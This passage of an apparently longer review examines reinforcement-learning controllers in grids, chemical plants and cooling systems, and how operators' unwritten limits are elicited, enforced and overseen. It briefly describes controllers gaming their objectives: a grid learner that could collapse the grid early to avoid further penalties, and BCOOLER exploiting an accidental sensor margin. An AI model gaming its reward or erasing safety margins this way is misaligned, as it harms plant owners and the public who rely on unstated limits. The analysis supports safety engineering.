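where η sets the size of the adjustment and d is the permitted cost. With d at zero, the weight can rise but never fall. Suppose η is 0.05 and every run ends in a collapse that costs 1. After 200 updates λ is 10, while the reward for surviving the whole month adds up to about 1, so the learner has little reason to care about anything except the penalty. The cost also arrives only at the moment of collapse, which tells the learner little about which of its earlier switches was the mistake.

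Adding up penalties over a run creates another problem, because a controller that collapses the grid on the second day incurs no further overload penalties. Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues kept their grid controller's reward mostly positive to avoid teaching it to collapse the grid early. Nobody has shown that this happened in RL2Grid, and the increase in overloads suggests that it was not the whole explanation.

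The comparison was also less fair because fixed code carried out the habits, while the learner had to learn from penalties how to meet the constraints. A fairer comparison would enforce the overload limit with a safety filter that simulates each proposed switch and rejects any that would overload a line.

### Learning a grid without the habits

Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues object to giving controllers habits like doing nothing unless the grid is at risk, because such a controller can't look for ways to cut power losses the rest of the time. They let theirs act at any time, subject to the simulator's rules about which actions are possible.

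The five-substation grid had 20 week-long scenarios. The controller trained on 18 of them, and two that were known to be difficult were held out for testing. Taking no action kept the grid running all week in only three of the 20. The most consistent controller design completed every scenario, including the two held out, in all five training runs. It needed only 100,000 to 130,000 training steps to do so reliably.

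That design trained against an "opponent", a program that disconnects lines without warning. Without the opponent, it needed roughly five to eight times as many steps. Training with sudden failures seems to have taught the controller some of what it might otherwise have learned from operators.

This is good evidence that a learner can do without operators' habits on a very small grid. The researchers did not test a version with them, so the habits might still have helped. The RL2Grid results suggest that learning unaided gets much harder as grids grow, although those runs also lasted a month instead of a week.

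### Tuning a recipe

In batch chemical plants, some of the operators' knowledge is already in the recipe, a fixed sequence of steps with a number attached to each. A simple recipe might be to fill a tank to a certain level, wait for a certain time, and open the outlet by a certain amount. Experts usually set these numbers by experience and trial and error.

Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, kept the steps of an operation recipe and let a learner choose the numbers in it. They used a simulated reactor that turns a raw material into a polymer. Its recipe has three phases and 14 numbers, including how fast to increase the feed, what temperature to aim for, and how strongly the temperature controller should react. The learner picks each number when the recipe reaches the step that uses it, based on the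 reactor's state at the time.

They compared the tuned recipes with a learner that controlled the feed and cooling water directly, and tested both from 50 starting conditions. The tuned recipes broke no limits and finished more than an hour sooner on average than the same recipe with fixed numbers. Of 288 trained versions of the direct controller, only 58 finished all 50 batches within the five-hour time limit, and only two of those broke limits less than 5% of the time. The better of the two broke a limit in 1.54% of the recorded states and was slower than the fixed recipe.

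The limits entered the training only as penalties in the reward. Penalties had not been enough on the grid, but here the learner made only 14 choices per batch and the recipe ruled out most possible mistakes. Fifty batches without a failure are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6% per batch.

Brandner and Lucia modelled their recipe on the behaviour of an optimal controller that plans ahead using equations for the reactor, rather than getting it from operators. The experiment is therefore evidence for the value of a recipe's structure. A recipe from a real plant might be worse, or might contain steps that protect something the simulator leaves out.

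A good reason to tune a recipe instead of replacing it is that tuning can preserve steps whose purpose nobody remembers. If operators always let the temperature settle before they increase the feed, a learner that changes only the numbers will do the same. The engineer still has to restrict the range of each number, because a learner allowed to set the waiting time to zero can remove the step.

### Experts that are sometimes wrong

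Operators' knowledge can be out of date or mistaken, and a learner that relies on it may perform worse as a result. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) tested this by giving learners deliberately weakened experts. The "experts" were existing control programs, so the results apply to operators only by analogy. The learners had to control a glass furnace, an aircraft flying in a circle, a running robot and the levels in four connected tanks.

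The study compared five ways of using an expert, of which three illustrate the main differences:

- **Head start.** The expert runs the process for the first part of training, and then the learner takes over.
- **Small corrections.** The expert stays in charge, and the learner adds a limited correction to each action.
- **Weighted choice.** At each step, the program picks either the expert's action or the learner's, favouring whichever it expects to do better.

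On the aircraft task, where a crash ends the run, expert help greatly raised scores. Out of a possible 10,000, a learner without an expert scored −6,099, compared with 9,651 with a head start and 9,409 with weighted choice. A learner that made small corrections to the expert's actions scored only 3,211, because the expert flew badly and the learner could not correct it enough.

The expert's help made little difference on the glass furnace, where the learner scored 5,406 on its own and between 5,405 and 5,424 with help. Berthelot and colleagues suggest simply using the existing furnace controller, but this is hard to reconcile with their own estimate that the controller achieved only 80% of what the unaided learner did.

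They then weakened the expert during training by putting its settings wrong. These are the aircraft scores:

| Use of the expert | Well-tuned expert | Badly tuned expert |
|---|---|---|
| Head start | 9,651 | −6,590 |
| Weighted choice | 9,409 | −4,745 |
| No expert | −6,099 | −6,099 |

The method that gained most from a good expert did worse with a bad one than with none. Berthelot and colleagues recommend the weighted-choice method when the expert may be badly tuned, but with such an expert it too lost about nine tenths of its advantage. When they instead added errors to the sensor readings or the expert's actions after training, only the small-corrections method kept a positive score on this task. No single method was the most robust to both kinds of error.

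An operator is less likely to give wrong settings than a rule that works except in a situation they forgot to mention. The learners in this study could also depart from the expert's advice as they gathered evidence, whereas a controller has to follow an outdated constraint until a person notices.

### Advice in a simulated control room

The controller in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) advised people in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant, whereas the simulated controllers described so far acted on their own.

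The advice came from two programs. The main one was an influence diagram, a network that links possible decisions to their likely effects and the cost of each outcome. It recommends the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | evidence)

Here h is a possible state of the plant, P is its probability given the instrument readings, and U is the value of taking action a in that state. An explosion in the methanol tank, for example, counts as a loss of about a million dollars. The diagram covers the next ten minutes in one-minute steps.

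The diagram can give only a recommended range, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A program trained by reinforcement learning then suggests an exact value, such as 5.6. If this value falls outside the range, the operator sees only the range, so the diagram acts as a safety filter on the learned advice.

The researchers say the diagram contains expert knowledge, but most of that knowledge consists of physical equations, such as the law relating a gas's pressure to its volume. Little of it resembles what an operator might say in an interview.

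The participants were 48 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. All had an alarm list and on-screen procedures, and 25 also had the advice. They dealt with three faults, and the researchers analysed the times of 21 people in each group.

| Fault | Average time to first reaction, without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic pressure control fails | 276 seconds | 107 seconds |
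| Main nitrogen supply fails | 267 seconds | 63 seconds |
| Temperature control fails | 190 seconds | 117 seconds (difference not significant) |

The group with advice did significantly worse on questions the researchers asked during the scenarios about what was happening in the plant. In a questionnaire afterwards, the two groups rated their own awareness about the same, so the participants may not have noticed the difference. Mietkiewicz and colleagues say that the advice reduced workload, but the overall workload score did not differ significantly between the groups, and only frustration was clearly lower with advice.

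Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) analysed the same experiment further in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*. They report in the abstract that the advice increased situational awareness, but their detailed results show a decrease. People reacted sooner with advice, but Abbas and colleagues found that the consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups.

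The experiment can't show which part of the advice helped, because no group had the diagram without the learned values. Experienced operators might also react differently from students. They would have more knowledge of their own to weigh against the advice, and more to lose if they stopped paying attention to the plant. An inattentive operator is less likely to notice when the advice breaks a limit that its designers didn't know about.

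### Limits that the simulator lacks

A simulator can show that a controller breaks a limit only if somebody has put that limit into the simulator. In *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, Montana, Jacobs and colleagues trained a controller to keep a simulated submarine reactor's cooling loop below a maximum temperature. In training, the temperature readings could be wrong by up to one degree. When the researchers tested the controller with larger errors, the loop went over the limit. They could find this weakness because the simulator included the limit and they thought to test with less accurate sensors.

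If a limit is missing from the simulator, test results won't reveal it, and including it as a constraint can even look like a mistake. Suppose the simulator for the invented water works leaves out rust. A controller that starts with the largest pump refills the tanks in three hours, while one that obeys the operator and starts with the smallest takes five. In simulation, the constraint adds two hours and has no benefit, because the simulator can't represent brown water, so an engineer who kept only the constraints that improved the score would delete this one.

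The same problem affects the grid results. RL2Grid puts almost no penalty on switching, so its scores don't reflect any wear on the switches that the do-nothing habit avoids. Marchesini and colleagues list other errors and omissions in the simulator. Real operators can't connect every element to every busbar. They put preventing a line from overheating above everything else, whereas the simulator just disconnects the line after a short overload. The simulator also doesn't distinguish on-site maintenance from remote maintenance, so a controller trained in it can't learn to take more care when a crew is there.

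Engineers can add each limit to the simulator as they learn of it, but the simulator will then have the same gaps as their list of constraints. Passing every test may therefore show only that the controller obeys the limits its designers already knew.

An experiment could measure what elicitation misses. The experimenters would build a simulated plant with, say, 20 limits that only they know. People would operate it for several weeks, long enough to develop habits. Engineers who had not seen the list of limits would then interview these operators, write constraints and train a controller to obey those constraints. The experimenters could count how many of the 20 limits the controller broke. None of the studies above did this. The operators would have weeks of experience instead of decades, but the experimenters would have a complete list of limits to compare with the elicited one.

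## Learned controllers in working plants

A working plant has limits that a simulator leaves out, so a learned controller that breaks an unwritten limit there can do real damage. A few companies have described what happened when they let learned controllers run plant equipment.

### Google's data centres

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a program that recommended cooling settings for data centres, and operators decided whether to use them. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that operators learned some better practices from it, such as spreading the load over more machines. But carrying out the recommendations by hand took too much effort, so the operators asked whether they could get the same savings without the manual work. By August 2018 the program was setting the cooling directly at several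 sites.

Every five minutes, the program takes readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It discards combinations whose predicted effects are too uncertain and any that break limits the operators defined. The data centre's own control system then checks the chosen settings against a second set of limits. Operators can switch the program off at any time, and the site's usual rules take over.

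The designers limited the program to a narrow operating range, which reduced the possible savings, and planned to widen it later. Its improvement over past efficiency still grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. One operator was amazed to see it use winter weather to produce colder water than normal. Gamble and Gao present this as a discovery and report no harm. But a controller that broke an unwritten limit would look much the same at first, because it would also be doing something operators had not done. Gamble and Gao do not explain how the operators compiled their list or how often anyone switched the program off.

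*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the system may only predict and optimise. Either kind of program searches for the cheapest settings its limits allow, so the distinction matters little here.

### Eighty-three limits for a cooling plant

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed account of limits. It describes a later trial with Trane, a supplier of building management systems, that tested a program called BCOOLER on a university campus and on a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, BCOOLER chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller ran each site on alternate days for three months. After adjusting for weather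 and demand, the researchers found that BCOOLER used 9% less energy than Trane's controller at one site and 13% less at the other.

The researchers drew up the limits from earlier experience and many discussions with Trane and the facility managers. They listed 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. The managers had never thought about constraints in this way. They could easily tell whether a particular situation broke a limit, but found it very difficult to list all the limits in advance. Volunteers in the sugar factory experiments had also answered questions better when they were about particular situations the volunteers had met.

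Some limits on readings allowed small breaches, which suggests using a penalty. However, the researchers found it very hard to get anyone to put a number on the penalty, so they filtered the possible actions instead:

1. The program generates combinations of settings and rejects those that break any of the 59 limits. This reduces roughly 10 million combinations to about 100,000.
2. Ten neural networks predict how high or low each limited reading will go over the next 15 minutes.
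3. For a reading that must stay at or below u, the program keeps a combination only if μ + σ ≤ u, where μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ is their standard deviation.
4. The program usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions, it tries a promising but uncertain one in order to learn from it.

Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F. If the networks predict 44.5°F on average with a standard deviation of 0.3°F, the two add up to 44.8°F and the program keeps the combination. If the standard deviation is 0.8°F instead, they add up to 45.3°F and the program rejects it.

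Over about 45 days controlling a site, BCOOLER would have made roughly 13,000 decisions, including about 650 of these experiments. The filter kept the experiments within the listed limits to the extent that its predictions were right.

A chiller, the machine that cools the water, must not switch on and off more than once every two hours, but the learner predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The researchers therefore used rules based on expert knowledge and past data to set the number of running chillers, instead of letting the learner control it. They left the order in which chillers rotate out of the trial because its effects last for weeks.

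The researchers also used experts' knowledge to test the model. Trane's controller had kept many settings constant, so a model trained on its records could predict well without using those settings. The researchers collected a few dozen relationships that experts knew and the data confirmed, for example that running too many chillers at low demand wastes energy. They then decided whether to put a new model into use mainly by checking its predictions against these relationships. An operator who struggles to list prohibitions may still be able to describe such relationships.

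### Limits that were too strict

The researchers found many mistakes in the list only once BCOOLER was running. Sometimes no combination of settings passed the filter, which they traced to conflicting limits. At other times, Trane's controller took actions that BCOOLER would have taken if its limits had allowed them. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. The researchers worked with Trane to correct each problem.

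All of these limits were too strict. Luo and colleagues do not report that BCOOLER exposed a missing limit by breaking it, and the published accounts from Google and from a Japanese chemical plant that uses a learned controller describe no such case either. This is only weak evidence that the lists were complete. Engineers soon notice an excessive limit because the program runs out of actions or saves less energy, but when a limit is missing, the program carries on normally, and any damage may appear months later in a part that nobody connects with the program.

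BCOOLER also removed a margin that existed by accident. The 45°F limit applied to a sensor in the shared supply pipe, but the chillers' own sensors read 2°F higher, so a chiller set to 45°F delivered water that the shared sensor measured at 43°F. BCOOLER learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still meet the limit. This was correct if the shared sensor was accurate, but if it was reading 2°F too low, the building was now getting water at 47°F. A manager who didn't know about the extra two degrees could not have listed them as a constraint.

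The building's system automatically returned control to Trane's rules if BCOOLER exceeded a limit by more than a tolerated amount or produced no action. Either side could also switch BCOOLER off if its recommendations made them uncomfortable, and Trane then had to turn it back on by hand. Luo and colleagues do not report how often people did this or what had worried them. A record of those occasions could have revealed limits that the interviews missed.

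### Two valves on a distillation column

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a distillation column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Ordinary automatic controls could not keep the liquid level steady, so operators adjusted two valves by hand. The control equipment maker Yokogawa (2022) reported that its reinforcement learning program had run the column for 35 days. The program had been in use for almost a year when Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, would adopt it permanently.

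Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes how the companies introduced the program. It first learned on a simulator. Engineers then refined it using the plant's data and the staff's knowledge, while operators typed its recommended valve settings into the control system. The program began controlling the valves directly only after that stage. The plant's separate safety equipment stayed in place, and staff could stop the program at any time. Yokogawa does not describe what knowledge the staff contributed or publish a list of limits.

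During the 35 days, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the program. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Apparently they could stop it but did not feel free to do so without asking. Each call was also a chance to find out whether the program had broken an unstated limit or had merely surprised someone. Yokogawa does not report what the valves were doing when the operators called. Staff say they later became comfortable with the program and learned from watching it.

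| Site | Where the limits came from | What enforced them | What people overrode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data centres | A list defined by operators | The program's filter, then the local control system | No figures published |
| Two buildings with BCOOLER | Earlier experience, and discussions with Trane and facility managers | The program's filter, the building's safety checks and an automatic switch-off | No figures published |
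| Yokkaichi distillation column | Staff knowledge and plant data, with no published list | Details unpublished, apart from separate safety equipment | Operators asked about stopping it, but no overrides reported |

All of the accounts come from the companies that built or supplied these systems, and a company has little reason to publicise a controller it switched off for good. One of the Yokkaichi staff said the program was 100% reliable, but all of the trials were short compared with the time it can take for a rarely reached limit to matter.

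### What has followed

Progress since then has been slower than the early announcements might suggest. In March 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* still based its case for commercial cooling on the two BCOOLER experiments, which it distinguished from a broad, lasting rollout. The hotel controller that Ali and colleagues described the same year only gives advice, and nobody carries it out. Yokogawa says the program at Yokkaichi is a routine part of operations and has cut steam use by 40%. It holds the liquid level within 5% of its target, and staff want to reduce that to about 2%. They also hope to use the program in the next stage of production, where they expect control to be harder.

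Evidence from waterworks is weaker. Donâncio and colleagues used records from a real waterworks to create a test problem for learning algorithms, so their work shows nothing about how a learned controller would run the pumps.

The European project AI4REALNET is developing AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic control. Its partners include the grid operators RTE and TenneT. The Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) says they also include the railway companies SBB and Deutsche Bahn and several countries' air traffic services. The project covers three arrangements: people in full control, people and AI learning from each other, and AI in full control.

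CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* summarises the work up to September 2025. The project built a screen that shows operators the AI's recommendations with supporting information, and connected it to simulators for all three industries. It also defined 12 test scenarios and 62 performance measures, including operators' workload and trust. Other programs simulate equipment failures and cyberattacks to test how well the AI performs under them.

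Some of the research lets operators shape the AI's decisions. In air traffic control, for example, a program proposes ways to divide the airspace, and people steer its search towards the ones they prefer. The project also used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their actions. CORDIS reports that a program trained to imitate good decisions outperformed standard reinforcement learning, but gives no figures.

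CORDIS mentions no live operation. In February 2026, AI4REALNET (2026) planned to combine its software on a virtual machine at RTE that April, with further releases up to March 2027. Operators are helping to design and test these tools, but the published results do not show whether the tools stay within unwritten limits on a real network.

### Official guidance

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, led the work with its Australian counterpart. The guidance is voluntary and covers AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes.

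CISA and its partners think operators' expertise is needed to gather good training data, particularly on unusual situations that affect safety. They advise companies to set safe operating bounds, limit AI's active control when no person is involved, and make sure the plant can return to conventional automation or manual control. They also advise against letting language models make safety decisions. But the guidance gives no method for getting limits from operators or for checking whether the list of limits is complete.

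A person can't realistically approve each action of a controller that acts every five minutes, or 288 times a day. CISA suggests using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to trigger human intervention, but these triggers work only for limits that somebody has written down.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

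Under the Act's human oversight requirements, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limitations, notice when it behaves abnormally, override its decisions and stop it in a safe state. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. Article 14 does not require anyone to collect operators' unwritten limits.

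Many learned controllers may fall outside these rules. The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), excludes AI used solely for the non-safety aspects of tasks such as improving performance, unless the AI's failure would endanger health and safety. A company that wants a controller to save electricity at a water works must therefore work out what could happen if the controller fails. If operators know of a dangerous combination of pump and valve but the company does not, the company could wrongly conclude that the controller is not high-risk.

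The Commission's draft guidelines further narrow the rules to organisations officially designated as critical entities, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Systems in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples that show how hard it is to separate high-risk AI from the rest. Anomaly detection is high-risk when it supports critical decisions about grid stability, but not when it flags anomalies for a grid operator to check. An AI pressure sensor in a water network is high-risk, while a program that forecasts electricity demand is not, because other systems handle safety. The consultation on the draft guidelines closed in June 2026, before the EU adopted the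 amendment, so the final version may differ.

### When operators stop practising

The guidance and the law both rely on people who can take over. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, who had earlier studied the steelworks' furnace operators, explained why automation can make people less able to do so. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave operators to watch the machines and step in when something goes wrong. Operators then lose manual skill from lack of practice, but the abnormal conditions in which they take over demand more skill than usual. They also know the plant less well, because people build that knowledge by acting and seeing the results, and recall it more easily when they use it often.

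Bainbridge pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant may have learned to run it by hand, but later ones cannot be expected to have the same skills. The most reliable automation, where operators rarely step in, may therefore need the greatest investment in training. Engineers trying to elicit constraints from operators face the same problem, because operators gain the relevant knowledge through the practice that automation removes.

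Operators at Yokkaichi may lose the manual skill that their fallback depends on. Staff were not worried about the learned controller because they could stop it and return to the normal control system. But that system had never managed to automate the two valves, so operators would have to adjust them by hand again. If a tenth of the operators left each year and newcomers never practised on the valves, fewer than half of the operators (0.9⁷, or 48%) would have done the job by hand after seven years.

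There is little direct evidence on whether operators lose skill when learned controllers run a plant. The students in Mietkiewicz and colleagues' simulated control room were less aware of the plant when they had computer advice, but a single session can't show whether experienced operators lose skill over years. CISA and its partners warn of skill erosion but give no measurements. Operators at Google and Yokkaichi say they learned new ways to run their equipment from the programs. They may have become better at normal running while losing the ability to handle an emergency, but neither company has published a test of this.

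A plant could run such a test by having operators control the valves for an hour on a calm shift, with the learned controller ready to take over again. Engineers could then compare the liquid level with records from before the controller was installed. Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator if they couldn't. The real plant is better for elicitation, because an engineer can ask afterwards what the operator avoided, including limits that the simulator doesn't contain.

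Engineers should elicit as much operator knowledge as they can before they hand over control, while operators still use it every day. But the list of constraints will need updating. During the BCOOLER trial, engineers changed the software that carried out its commands several times. Chillers gradually lose efficiency as dirt builds up and regain it when someone cleans them, and recalibrating a sensor can suddenly change its readings. BCOOLER retrained its model every day, so its predictions could adapt to these changes, but people still had to correct the limits. If a technician recalibrates a sensor and its readings rise by 2°F, an upper limit of 45°F becomes two degrees stricter.

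If each limit were linked to the equipment and sensors it depends on, maintenance on any of them could automatically trigger a review of that limit. As fewer operators remember running the plant by hand, records of when and why operators stop the controller, or ask to stop it, may become the main source of new constraints.
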